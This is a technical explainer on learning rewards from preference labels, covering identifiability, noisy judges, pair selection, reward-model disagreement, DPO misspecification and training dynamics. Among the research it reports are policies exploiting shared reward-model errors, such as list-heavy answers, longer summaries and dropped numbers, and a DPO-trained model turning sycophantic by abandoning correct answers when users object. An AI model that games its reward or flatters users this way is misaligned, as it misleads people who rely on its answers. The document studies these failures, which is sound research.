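Suppose a task has three outcomes, worth 0, $m$ and 1, with $m$ between 0 and 1. An agent must choose between getting $m$ for sure and a gamble with equal chances of 0 and 1. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should gamble if $m$ is 0.4 and take the sure outcome if $m$ is 0.6.

| | $m = 0.4$ | $m = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| Best choice | Gamble | Sure outcome |
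| Noiseless judge | 1 over $m$, $m$ over 0, 1 over 0 | 1 over $m$, $m$ over 0, 1 over 0 |
| Noisy judge prefers $m$ to 0 | 60% | 65% |
| Noisy judge prefers 1 to $m$ | 65% | 60% |
| Noisy judge prefers 1 to 0 | 73% | 73% |

A noiseless judge who compares outcomes gives the same labels in both cases, however many labels we collect. The labels show only the order of the outcomes (ordinal information), but the choice depends on how far apart the outcomes are (cardinal information).

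With a noisy judge, we can compare the error rates on two pairs. If the judge prefers $m$ to 0 less reliably than it prefers 1 to $m$, then $m$ is closer to 0. The difference in error rates is small, so it takes roughly 1,150 labels, split evenly between the two pairs, to have a 95% chance of making the right choice.

A more careful judge is not always more useful. If the outcomes were worth 0, 40 and 100 to a Bradley–Terry judge, we would expect the judge to misorder the closest pair, 0 and 40, about once in 2 × 10¹⁷ labels. The theorem would still apply, but no real dataset could distinguish this judge from a noiseless one.

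One can also get the missing information without relying on mistakes. If a noiseless judge compares the sure outcome with the gamble, one label settles the choice. Changing the gamble's odds after each answer can narrow $m$ to an interval about 0.001 wide in ten labels. Another option is to ask how strong each preference is. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes a method that ranks comparisons by strength. If the preference for 1 over $m$ is stronger than the preference for $m$ over 0, $m$ is below one half.

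Even when nothing depends on chance, a chatbot's optimal policy under the KL-regularized objective depends on the size of the reward gaps between answers as well as their order. Noiseless labels give only the order, so they cannot determine this policy either.

### How mistakes reveal the size of a difference

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two rewards is the logarithm of the odds:

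$$r(y_1) - r(y_2) = \log \frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the probability of preferring the first answer. A preference of 60% therefore corresponds to a gap of 0.4. Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and that many other kinds of noise would not reveal the gaps.

Suppose a judge picks the worse outcome 10% of the time on every pair, perhaps by pressing the wrong button. The labels then favor the better outcome 90% of the time, whatever $m$ is. A Bradley–Terry fit therefore places $m$ halfway between the other two outcomes, so the sure outcome and the gamble always look equally good.

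A less drastic error in the noise model may do little harm. Suppose judges prefer $m$ to the worst outcome 99% of the time and the best outcome to $m$ 60% of the time. With the worst outcome fixed at 0 and the best at 1, the logistic formula gives $m$ a value of 0.92. If the judges' noise follows a normal distribution, the correct value is 0.90. The error changes the choice between $m$ and a gamble on the other two outcomes only if the chance of winning lies between those two values. When that chance is 50%, any noise model gives the right choice as long as wider gaps always produce fewer mistakes. It often matters more whether every pair follows the same curve than whether that curve is exactly logistic.

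### Judges who add up rewards

The usual model also assumes that a judge adds up the rewards in each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, examine that assumption for clips of equal length. They call a model of the judge identifiable if unlimited labels on all such clips are always enough to recover the optimal policies, and they prove that the summed-reward model is not identifiable in several situations.

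Without noise, preference labels can fail to determine the best behavior even in a task that involves no chance. In a task like one they construct, an agent can leave at once, with a penalty of 10, or take a longer, two-step route. If each step has a penalty of 4, the longer route is better, with a total penalty of 8. If each has a penalty of 6, the total is 12 and the agent should leave at once. But a judge who compares single steps prefers either step of the longer route to the immediate exit in both cases, so the labels are identical.

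When an agent can affect how long a task lasts, adding a constant to every step's reward can change the best policy, and adding noise does not solve this problem. Suppose an agent is five steps from its goal and receives −1 per step until it arrives. Going straight there gives −5, while wandering for 20 steps first gives −25, so the agent should go straight there. If every step's reward is 2 higher, going straight there gives 5 and wandering first gives 25, so the best policy is never to arrive.

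A judge who compares three-step clips from this task gets a total of −3 for each clip with the first reward and 3 for each clip with the second. The difference between clips is zero with either reward, so the labels split evenly. More generally, adding a constant to the reward at every step changes the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount and leaves the probability of every label unchanged. The labels therefore cannot determine whether the agent should finish or loiter.

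Knox and colleagues ran into this problem in grid worlds where reaching the goal ends the task. Without a special fix, learning from summed rewards performed extremely badly with both simulated and human labels. They suggest that the problem may partly explain why researchers often force every run to have the same length, since the constant then adds the same amount to every run. The stronger theorem of Skalse and colleagues avoids the problem by using comparisons between clips of different lengths. Adding 2 to the reward at every step raises a four-step clip's total by 2 more than a three-step clip's, which changes how often the judge prefers the longer clip.

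Labels on single-step clips also contain no information about the discount. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 1 now or 1.5 one step later. It should wait if the discount is 0.9, since the later reward is then worth 1.35, and take the immediate reward if the discount is 0.5. The single-step labels are the same in both cases. Chatbot training usually treats a complete answer as one step, so the discount makes no difference if the task ends there. It would matter in a conversation where a clarifying question now leads to a better answer later.

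### Judges who look for mistakes

Knox and colleagues also doubt that people judge clips by adding up rewards. They describe two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In one, the car heads straight for the wall but has not yet hit it. In the other, it escapes a likely crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward, because the scrape is the only damage in either clip, but most viewers would probably prefer the second.

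They propose that people judge a clip by its regret, which is how much expected return its actions gave up compared with the best available actions. For a clip $\sigma$ with states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$,

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big], \qquad P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \sigma\big(\text{regret}(\sigma_2) - \text{regret}(\sigma_1)\big).$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the best expected return from state $s$, $Q^*(s,a)$ is the best expected return after taking action $a$ in $s$, and the $\sigma$ before the large parentheses is the logistic function. In the task with a reward of −1 per step, a step toward the goal has zero regret. A step away has a regret of 2, one for the wasted step and one for the step needed to undo it. A judge who uses regret prefers two steps toward the goal over two steps away 98% of the time, while a judge who adds up rewards is indifferent.

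Knox and colleagues prove that labels based on regret are always enough to recover the optimal policies, with or without noise. Optimal clips have zero regret and all others have positive regret, so the most preferred clips contain all the optimal actions and no others. In the earlier example, when $m$ is 0.4, the gamble has zero regret, even if the agent loses, and the sure outcome has a regret of 0.1. When $m$ is 0.6, the values swap, so a noiseless judge who labels by regret gives different labels in the two cases.

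This requires a lot of the judge, who must recognize the best action and ignore luck. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that people will do this less well where they have less expertise. They also suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or the labeling interface can influence which they do. To test the regret model, they asked online workers to compare clips of a delivery vehicle that earned 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. Regret predicted the workers' preferences better than summed rewards did, and policies learned with the regret model also performed better. The task involved no chance, so the experiment did not test whether people can ignore luck.

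The choice between the two models makes no difference for ordinary chatbot comparisons. The models give the same probabilities when both clips start from the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. Two complete answers to the same prompt meet these conditions, but two excerpts from an agent's unfinished work usually do not.

Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, argue that regret should also depend on which policy produced the clip. Suppose the best action leads to a state from which an optimal agent would earn 20, but the agent in the clip would earn only 5. Knox and colleagues' formula assumes that the agent will continue optimally, so it gives that action a regret of 0, while Cho and colleagues' version gives it 15.

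The difference matters when a dataset mixes clips from good and bad policies. Labels on the good policy's clips may favor one state and labels on the bad policy's clips another. If the learning method assumes that every clip came from an optimal policy, it attributes the conflict to chance in the environment and can learn the wrong preference. Cho and colleagues record the policy behind each clip and use it in training. They report that this substantially improved performance on simulated robot tasks. But a person who sees only the clip doesn't know how the agent would have continued, so human labels may not follow this model.

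Cho and colleagues also show that when agents receive a bonus for randomness, regret is the same for all rewards with the same optimal policy. Two judges whose rewards differ only by potential shaping could disagree on most clips if they judged by total reward, but they would agree, apart from random mistakes, if they judged by regret.

### Which pairs the judges compared

The theorems assume that judges compare every possible pair, which no real project can do. If researchers fit a separate reward for each answer, they can rank two answers only if a chain of comparisons connects them. According to *DIAL* (2026), a paper on combining AI judges with human labels, comparisons among $N$ items in $C$ unconnected groups determine $N - C$ independent reward gaps. A dataset with one pair for each of 20,000 prompts has 40,000 answers in 20,000 groups, so it determines one gap per prompt and nothing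 about any other answer.

With a limited number of labels, a chain of comparisons may not be enough to determine the reward. *ResponseRank* notes that the fit has a unique solution, up to a constant, only if the comparisons are strongly connected, which means that a chain of wins leads from each answer to every other. If one answer won all its comparisons, raising its reward would always improve the fit. Developers can prevent this with a penalty on large rewards, but the penalty then partly determines how far ahead that answer is.

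In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) works through an example in which comparing rewards across unconnected groups gives the wrong order. An operator decides whether to keep or replace an engine with either low or high mileage, and judges compare only the two actions for the same engine. The last column gives the rewards implied by the optimal policy, which is how DPO represents rewards.

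| Engine | Action | True reward | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low mileage | Keep | 1.0 | 0.24 |
| Low mileage | Replace | −0.5 | −1.26 |
| High mileage | Keep | 0.2 | 0.30 |
| High mileage | Replace | −0.5 | −0.40 |

Within each mileage level, the gaps of 1.5 and 0.7 are correct. But the recovered rewards rank keeping the high-mileage engine slightly above keeping the low-mileage one, when it is actually much worse. The same error can occur if a developer uses such rewards to compare answers to different prompts.

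In real reward models, labels can also determine the reward of answers that were never compared, because the models score answers by shared features. If the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's accuracy and length, for example, labels on a few answers can determine both weights, and therefore the reward of other answers. *DIAL* gives the exact condition for linear models, which is that the compared pairs must differ in enough independent ways to determine every weight.

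If one answer in every pair is both more accurate and longer by one unit, the labels determine only the sum of the reward's weights on accuracy and length. If that sum is 2, the weights could be 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2, and all of these fit the labels equally well. For a new pair in which one answer is a unit more accurate but a unit shorter, the reward for that answer would exceed the other's by 2, 0 or −2, respectively. Labels on a few pairs of equally long answers that differ in accuracy would help separate the two weights, but more labels on the original kind of pair would not.

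Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, connect the choice of pairs to the quality of the final policy. They consider the directions in which the model's parameters could change and affect the compared reward gaps. Comparisons can provide information only about these directions, which together form what they call the identifiable subspace. If every answer has its own reward, the subspace leaves out only the constant for each prompt. The chosen pairs must then cover all of these directions. With $n$ labels, the DPO policy falls short of the best value of the KL-regularized objective by an amount roughly proportional to

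$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma^{-1}\big),$$

where $\Sigma$ measures how much the chosen pairs reveal about each direction and $I$ measures how strongly each direction affects the policy. They also prove that no other way of learning from the same pairs can do better by more than a constant factor.

Suppose there are only two directions, with effects on the policy of 0.25 and 0.01, and each label gives information about one of them. If judges split their labels evenly, the trace is 0.25/0.5 + 0.01/0.5 = 0.52. The best split uses five sixths of the labels for the more important direction and lowers the trace to 0.36, so it needs about 31% fewer labels for the same result. If all the labels went to that direction, the second term would have no finite value.

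Han and colleagues compared several ways of choosing pairs in simulations with a known reward. Choosing the reference policy's most common answers worked poorly, and adding labels barely helped. Choosing pairs uniformly worked better, and minimizing the trace worked best. Real datasets often come from sampling the reference policy, which also favors its most common answers. In experiments with language models, they used their method to select half or 60% of Anthropic's 160,800 training pairs. The resulting policies won more often than policies trained on the same number of arbitrarily chosen pairs, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

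### Assuming the wrong kind of judge

If judges label by regret but researchers assume the judges add up rewards, the fitted reward for each step is the negative of its regret plus an unknown constant $c$. In the task with a reward of −1 per step, a step toward the goal then has a fitted reward of $c$ and a step away has $c - 2$. If $c$ is zero, the fitted reward is the original reward with potential shaping, so the optimal policy is unchanged. If $c$ is 1.5, a step away and a step back earn 1 point in total, and the agent can earn more by going back and forth than by finishing. Both values of $c$ fit labels on equal-length clips perfectly, so researchers could not detect the problem from the quality of the fit.

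Judges may also examine some pairs more carefully than others. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models the log-odds of a preference as

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_{ij}\,(v_i - v_j) + d_{ij},$$

where $v$ is the reward that the judge would give after careful thought, $a_{ij}$ is the attention paid to the pair and $d_{ij}$ is a default tendency to pick one side. In the gamble example, suppose that $m$ is 0.6 but judges pay only half as much attention when comparing $m$ with 0. They prefer $m$ to 0 57% of the time and 1 to $m$ 60% of the time. A Bradley–Terry fit to those two pairs puts $m$ at 0.43 of the way from 0 to 1, so an agent trained on it would gamble when it should take the sure outcome. The majority is right on every pair, and no number of additional labels of the same kind would correct the error.

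The paper proves that if attention and defaults can take any values, every possible reward fits the labels perfectly, because the defaults can account for whatever the reward doesn't explain. A larger reward model doesn't solve this. If we assume there are no defaults, the labels determine which answer in each pair is better but not by how much, as with a noiseless judge. Letting attention take any value is a worst case, since in practice it probably follows some pattern that researchers could measure.

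Asking judges whether an answer meets a fixed standard can sometimes provide information that comparisons lack. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each answer an average reward and a spread, because some answers divide judges more than others. Pairwise labels cannot determine the size of either, since they stay the same if we multiply all the averages and spreads by the same number. The paper proposes also asking whether each answer exceeds two fixed standards. For example, if "acceptable" is set at 0 and "excellent" at 1, and 84% of judges call an answer acceptable while 50% call it excellent, its average and spread must both be 1. This works only if judges understand the standards in the same way.

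A judge may be so unreliable that they tend to prefer the worse answer. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) estimates a trust level for each judge, which can be negative, and multiplies the reward difference by it. If we reverse the sign of every trust level and every reward, all the label probabilities stay the same. We can therefore learn from the data that two judges tend to contradict each other, but not which of them is right. In the paper's method, the reward's starting values determine whether training arrives at the true ranking or its reverse. Knowing that a particular judge is better than chance would be enough to identify the true ranking.

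*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) lets judges with several objectives call two options incomparable instead of choosing one, for example when one is faster and the other safer. Even with this extra answer, unlimited labels determine only the sum of the objectives. With two objectives, the labels don't determine which is which or how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the labels. A policy that maximizes the sum is still correct, but a developer who later wanted to give safety more weight would not know which part of the learned reward to increase.

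Researchers have studied wrong models of the judge more thoroughly for demonstrations, where the data are a person's own actions, than for preference labels. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that standard models ignore well-known human tendencies, such as avoiding risk and discounting the near future more steeply than the distant future. In earlier work they review, Freedman and colleagues (2020) found that a wrong assumption about which options a person had can lead to catastrophic errors in the inferred reward. Chan and colleagues (2021) found that wrong models of behavior can cause large errors, but that the errors shrink as the models become more accurate.

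## How rewards that fit the same labels lead to different policies

Two reward models trained on the same labels, differing only in random seed, usually have almost the same ranking accuracy. But they can score unfamiliar outputs very differently, and training a policy tends to move it toward such outputs.

### Equal accuracy, different choices

To measure how much such models can differ, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The copies of each size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting parameters and the sample of text each copy read. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same labels, with a new seed each time, to get 25 reward models of each size for summarizing Reddit posts and another 25 for giving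 helpful answers in dialogue.

The 25 models had similar accuracy on held-out labels. The largest ones averaged 71.4% on summaries (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% on helpfulness (standard deviation 0.6 points).

The models were then used for best-of-n sampling, which generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward. The table shows how often two of the largest summary models picked the same output.

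| Outputs to choose from | By chance | Different pretraining seeds | Same pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 78% | 86% |
| 4 | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| 16 | 6% | 40% | 57% |
| 64 | 2% | 26% | 43% |

Across both tasks and all three sizes, two models with different pretraining seeds picked different outputs from a set of 16 more than half the time. Some of these disagreements were probably harmless, because the best two of 16 summaries may be about equally good.

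When one of the largest reward models for summaries picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its pick 2.21 points above its average for a single sample. Reward models with a different pretraining seed put the improvement at only 1.68 points, so about a quarter of the apparent gain disappeared. Models with the same pretraining seed put it at 1.96, so a developer who checks one reward model against another from the same pretrained network will underestimate how much the first model overstates the gain.

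As in the earlier example with accuracy and length, many rewards fit the labels equally well, so the labels alone don't determine which one training produces. In this experiment, much of the difference came from pretraining, before the models had seen any labels.

Reinforcement learning made the disagreement between reward models worse. Every 2,000 steps, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt from the policy and compared how the reward models ranked them. The rankings became less similar as each policy adapted to the reward model that trained it, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the reward models had different pretraining seeds.

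With the smallest reward models, lowering the penalty weight β eventually made the summaries worse. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 reduced their average score under a much larger reward model from −0.40 to −1.78. Even the strongest penalty tested, which allowed the least improvement, gave a better score than that (−0.97).

### What combining reward models fixed

If reward models make different mistakes, combining their scores should cancel some of them. But adding a constant to all of a model's scores for a prompt doesn't change how well it fits Bradley–Terry labels. This constant can differ between models, so the median or minimum of their scores could depend on arbitrary constants. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair toward zero.

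The experiments combined five reward models at a time and measured how often the chosen outputs beat the starting model's. The table gives the results for the largest models when the combined score was the average of the five models' scores.

| Reward used to choose | Summaries, best of 64 | Helpful answers, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five with the same pretraining seed | 87.3% | 80.5% |
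| Five with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |

The judge here was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same labels, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' mistakes. The researchers repeated the comparison with PaLM 2 as the judge, which was not trained on those labels. The combinations still beat single models, but by PaLM 2's ratings, further reinforcement learning made the outputs worse in more cases.

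Combining reward models did not stop the policy from exploiting mistakes the models all shared. In the labeled helpfulness data, about 8% of both chosen and rejected answers were lists, but after training with the combined reward, about half of the policy's answers were lists. In a second task, summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the original post. In a third task, which rewarded factual consistency, the policy learned to write shorter summaries and leave out numbers.

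Eisenstein and colleagues note that combinations of models are good at detecting uncertainty about close decisions but can miss it far from the training data. For example, if the labels slightly favor longer summaries, every model may extend that preference to lengths no judge saw. Agreement between reward models is therefore weak evidence that the reward is right, though disagreement is a useful warning.

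### How much reward models vary

Later measurements confirm that reward models trained alike can give very different scores, though part of the difference is harmless. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. For each test prompt, they calculated how much the reward for the better answer varied across the ten models, and how much the gap between the two answers' rewards varied. This differs from the variance of one model's rewards across outputs, which affects how fast a policy learns. The rewards were on a scale from 1 to 20.

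| Test set | Average variance of the reward | Average variance of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Harder chat | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

A variance of 4 corresponds to a standard deviation of 2 points. Most of the variation in reasoning scores disappears in the gap between two answers' scores, so it came from offsets that don't affect which answer wins. More of the variation remains in ordinary chat. The table doesn't show how often the models disagreed about the winner, since that also depends on how large the gaps usually were.

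*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes a similar set of ten reward models, possibly the same one, with variances from 3 to 14. All ten shared one frozen copy of Gemma 2B, a small Google model, and differed only in the output layer. The set therefore excludes differences in pretraining, which mattered most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, so it probably understates how much reward models can vary.

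Average benchmark scores can hide this variation. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a reward model's overall score varied by only about 0.011 across five training seeds, but its score in a category that requires distinguishing subtly different answers varied by 0.072.

Starting from a different pretrained model adds systematic differences. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models trained from Llama and Gemma on identical data with identical settings differed consistently in the values they favored. The same differences were already present in the probabilities that the original language models gave to text. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models also slightly favor outputs from the language model they were built on, regardless of the preference data they were trained on.

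Banerjee and colleagues use a simple example to show how uncertain rewards can harm a policy. It has three answers, and the worst one has the least certain reward estimate. They simulated 1,000 sets of estimates and trained a policy on each, starting from equal probabilities. The policy ended up worse than the starting point 39% of the time, but only 0.15% of the time when training also accounted for each estimate's uncertainty. In practice, developers would first have to estimate that uncertainty, and a set of reward models that all make the same mistake would underestimate it.

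### When the same outcomes become more or less likely

Two rewards can also lead to different policies when all the outputs are familiar, if familiar outcomes become more or less likely, as in the earlier example of a risky action. The table compares three reward functions for an action with two possible outcomes that were equally likely during training.

| Rewards for the two outcomes | Average at 50–50 | Average at 80–20 |
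|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 10 and −9 | 0.5 | 6.2 |

If the agent can instead take a sure reward of 0.6, the sure reward is the better choice under all three reward functions during training. Once the odds become 80 to 20, the risky action is better under the first and third, while the sure reward is still better under the second.

By the transfer theorem of Skalse and colleagues, the average at the new odds can take any value. To see why, let the two rewards be $a$ and $b$, and let $L$ be the average we want at the new odds:

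$$0.5a + 0.5b = 0.5, \qquad 0.8a + 0.2b = L.$$

These two equations always have a solution. For an average of −100, for instance, the rewards are −167 and 168.

The theorem allows rewards of any size, which makes small changes look worse than they usually are. If rewards must lie between −10 and 10 and the odds change only from 50–50 to 51–49, the new average must be between 0.31 and 0.69. A developer who can limit the size of the rewards can therefore limit the harm from small changes.

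The theorem applies to any data that depend only on action values, which are the expected returns from each action in the training environment. Demonstrations are one example, whether the demonstrator always takes the best action or takes better actions more often. Labels from judges who assess clips by regret are another, because regret is the difference between two action values. Such labels determine an optimal policy for the training environment, but they can't guarantee a good policy once the odds of each outcome change.

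Judges who compare the returns of the actual outcomes avoid this problem because they see each one separately. A Bradley–Terry judge would prefer the first outcome to the second 73% of the time under the first reward function, 27% under the second and almost always under the third. Labels from a judge who never makes mistakes would distinguish the second reward function from the other two, but not the first from the third, because those two rank the outcomes in the same order.

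Comparing returns doesn't help with outcomes that never occurred in training. Suppose a third outcome becomes possible after training and happens 10% of the time. If one reward model gives it 20 and another gives it −20, their averages for the action differ by 4 points, but no training label could have favored either model. The reward for that outcome depends on how the model extrapolates, which varied with the seed in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment.

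The theorem no longer applies if the reward depends only on the state and the action, but this is a strong assumption for an agent that runs commands on a computer. It would require a command to receive the same reward whether it succeeds or deletes a file. The theorem matters little for a chatbot that gives a single answer, because the judge sees everything the reward is meant to measure.

### When DPO depends on how often judges compared each pair

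DPO has no separate reward model, so the only rewards it can learn are those that its policy can represent. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, showed that this can make the result depend on how often judges compared each pair. With unlimited labels from judges whose true reward is $r^*$, DPO finds the reward $r$ that minimizes

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} n_{\text{pair}}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{pair}}(r^*)\,\|\,p_{\text{pair}}(r)\big)$$

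among the rewards that the policy can represent. Here $n_{\text{pair}}$ is the number of times judges compared a pair, and $p_{\text{pair}}$ is the probability that its first answer wins. If the policy can represent $r^*$, every term can be zero at once, and the counts don't matter as long as the comparisons connect all the answers. Otherwise, DPO has to fit some pairs badly, and it fits the most common ones best.

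Their example has three answers and a policy with a single adjustable number $\theta$. The rewards are 1 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C, which matches the third judge's ranking in the opening example. The policy gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so making A more likely than C makes B less likely than C. The judges rank both A and B above C, but no value of $\theta$ can produce that ranking. The table shows the result with $\beta = 1$ when nearly all comparisons involve the same pair.

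| Most common comparison | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| A and C | 67% | 9% | 24% | 0.85 |
| A and B | 19% | 51% | 31% | 1.20 |
| B and C | 2% | 87% | 12% | 1.75 |

Judges have the same preferences in every row. When they mostly compare A with C, DPO correctly learns that A is better than C, but this lowers the probability of B, the best answer, and leaves the policy worse than before training. If judges compare A with B as often as B with C, DPO moves the policy in the wrong direction once comparisons of A with C are more than about 3.6 times as common as each of the other two.

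A separate reward model that can give each answer its own number would learn the correct rewards in all three cases. Training the same limited policy on those rewards would give B about 67%, A 9% and C 24%. DPO gives nearly the same probabilities when A and C dominate, but with A's and B's swapped. The separate reward model only has this advantage if it is flexible enough, because one that can't represent the judges' preferences also has to fit some pairs less well to fit others better.

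Gopalan and colleagues argue that real language models face this problem because they have far fewer parameters than there are possible answers. They propose AuxDPO, which gives each answer in the dataset an extra adjustable number to account for the part of the reward that the policy can't represent. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions in many subjects. Its accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. The experiment did not measure how closely the model could represent the judges' preferences, so the extra numbers may have helped for another reason.

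### When DPO and reward-based training favor the same answer

The reference policy can also lead the two methods to different results. Under the KL-regularized objective, the optimal policy's log-odds for a chosen answer $y_w$ against a rejected answer $y_l$ are

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi^*(y_l)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)} + \frac{r(y_w)-r(y_l)}{\beta}.$$

If the reference policy favors the rejected answer strongly enough, the optimal policy will too. With a reward gap of 1 and $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal policy favors the chosen answer only if the reference policy makes the rejected answer less than about 7.4 times as likely as the chosen one. DPO has no such limit when a pair has only one label, because its loss keeps falling as the chosen answer becomes relatively more likely.

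*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that DPO and reward-based training have equivalent objectives only if the optimal policy favors the chosen answer in every pair. This condition is unnecessary if each pair has many labels, with both verdicts in the right proportions, and the policy can represent the true reward. The two methods then have the same optimum whichever answer the reference policy favors. With one label per pair, the condition is not enough, because DPO can still push the policy past the optimum for the true reward. The condition is more useful for predicting whether the two methods will favor the same answer.

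Yang and colleagues found that the condition failed for 45.5% of pairs when the reference policy was Llama 3 8B Instruct and $\beta$ was 0.1. The reward term in the equation averaged only 0.20, while the reference policy's log-odds had a standard deviation of 46.7. Some of that spread must come from length, because each additional word lowers the probability of the whole answer. A reference policy can give a rejected answer a higher probability just because it is shorter, so the 45.5% doesn't measure how often the model has bad judgment.

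The DPO loss can be low even when the policy doesn't favor the chosen answer. Suppose the reference policy's log-odds for the chosen answer over the rejected one are −47, about one standard deviation below zero. By the time training has made the two answers equally likely, the loss has already fallen from 0.69 to 0.009, which leaves very little gradient to make the chosen answer more likely than the rejected one.

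To test the effect of a poor reference policy, Yang and colleagues first trained Llama to imitate rejected answers from 20% to 40% of the data. They then trained it on the remaining preference labels with either DPO or their own method, CPO, which adds a margin so that training keeps correcting pairs where the reference favors the rejected answer. Adjusted for answer length, win rates were 15–17% for the DPO policies and 24–28% for the CPO policies. The labels and starting models were the same, so the difference came from the loss. The researchers did not report a result from the same judge for DPO with a reference that hadn't been trained on rejected answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much the poor reference lowered DPO's win rate.

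### Sycophancy from data that looked neutral

Even when the training method works as intended, labels can teach a behavior that nobody would notice by reading the labels. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a model gives a correct answer and then switches to a wrong one when the user objects. The test used 1,000 factual questions and 11 objections, ranging from "Are you sure?" to an angry demand for a correction. OLMo 3 7B switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterward.

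In about half of the model's 260,000 preference pairs, the preferred response came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, following the size rule that Geng and colleagues tested. Training on these pairs alone gave a sycophancy rate of 35%, and training on them with the labels reversed gave 0.6%.

Nothing in the pairs seemed to encourage sycophancy. Only 4% of the examples in the dataset had more than one turn, and a user corrected a fact in just 11 examples. A language model that checked every pair found that 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones agreed with a view the user expressed. When only one answer accepted a user's false claim, it was the chosen answer just 10.6% of the time. Someone reading these labels would probably conclude that they discourage sycophancy.

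Blank and colleagues propose an explanation based on the reward that best fits size-rule labels. This reward is the logarithm of how many times more likely the larger model is to produce an answer than the smaller one, so it favors anything the larger model does more often. Qwen3 32B gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. A reward for good answers and a reward for resembling the larger model could therefore rank nearly all the training pairs the same way but favor opposite responses when a user objects to a correct answer.

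To test this, the researchers trained 15 models, each on preference pairs from a different combination of two of nine teacher models. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy rates. Larger teachers also tended to be more sycophantic, so the correlation may partly reflect other differences between large and small models.

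How developers built the pairs strongly affected sycophancy. Most of OLMo 3's other pairs came from a pool of 23 models, with GPT-4.1 selecting the better and worse answers. Training on those pairs alone produced less than half of the increase in sycophancy. The original Tülu 3 data, which also relied on a GPT judge, slightly reduced sycophancy. When Blank and colleagues kept the Tülu 3 prompts but generated new answers with the two Qwen3 models, the rate of sycophancy more than doubled.

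Removing as many as 60,000 suspicious pairs made no difference to the sycophancy, although the same filtering method had previously eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behavior by removing 30,000. When the researchers trained on random subsets of the size-rule pairs, they needed at least 75,000 to reach the full level of sycophancy, which suggests that each pair contributes very little. Six other preference-training methods produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO. Training the model to imitate only the chosen answers produced less than half of DPO's increase, so most of the effect came from the contrast between the two teachers.

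The experiments covered models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and one form of sycophancy. Blank and colleagues suggest pairing teachers with similar sycophancy rates or letting a judge choose from a large pool of models. Matching the teachers requires developers to know in advance which behavior to measure, and they could not have identified sycophancy from the labels.

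## Which reward errors training ignores and which change the outcome

The formula for the optimal policy describes the policy that training would reach if it ran long enough. Real training usually stops after a few passes over the prompts, so the result also depends on which outputs gain probability first. A large reward error on an output that the model almost never produces may have no visible effect before training stops, while a smaller error on a common output can shift probability toward worse outputs.

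### How policy gradient moves probability

PPO, GRPO and similar algorithms are policy gradient methods. Each update makes the sampled outputs that scored above average more likely and the others less likely. Common outputs appear in more updates, so they have more influence.

The simplest policy has one adjustable number per output, its logit, and gives each output a probability proportional to $e$ raised to its logit. With very small steps and no KL penalty, the logit changes at the rate

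$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\text{logit}(y) = \pi(y)\,\big[r(y) - \bar r\,\big],$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's current average reward. An output's pull on training is therefore its probability times how far its reward exceeds the average.

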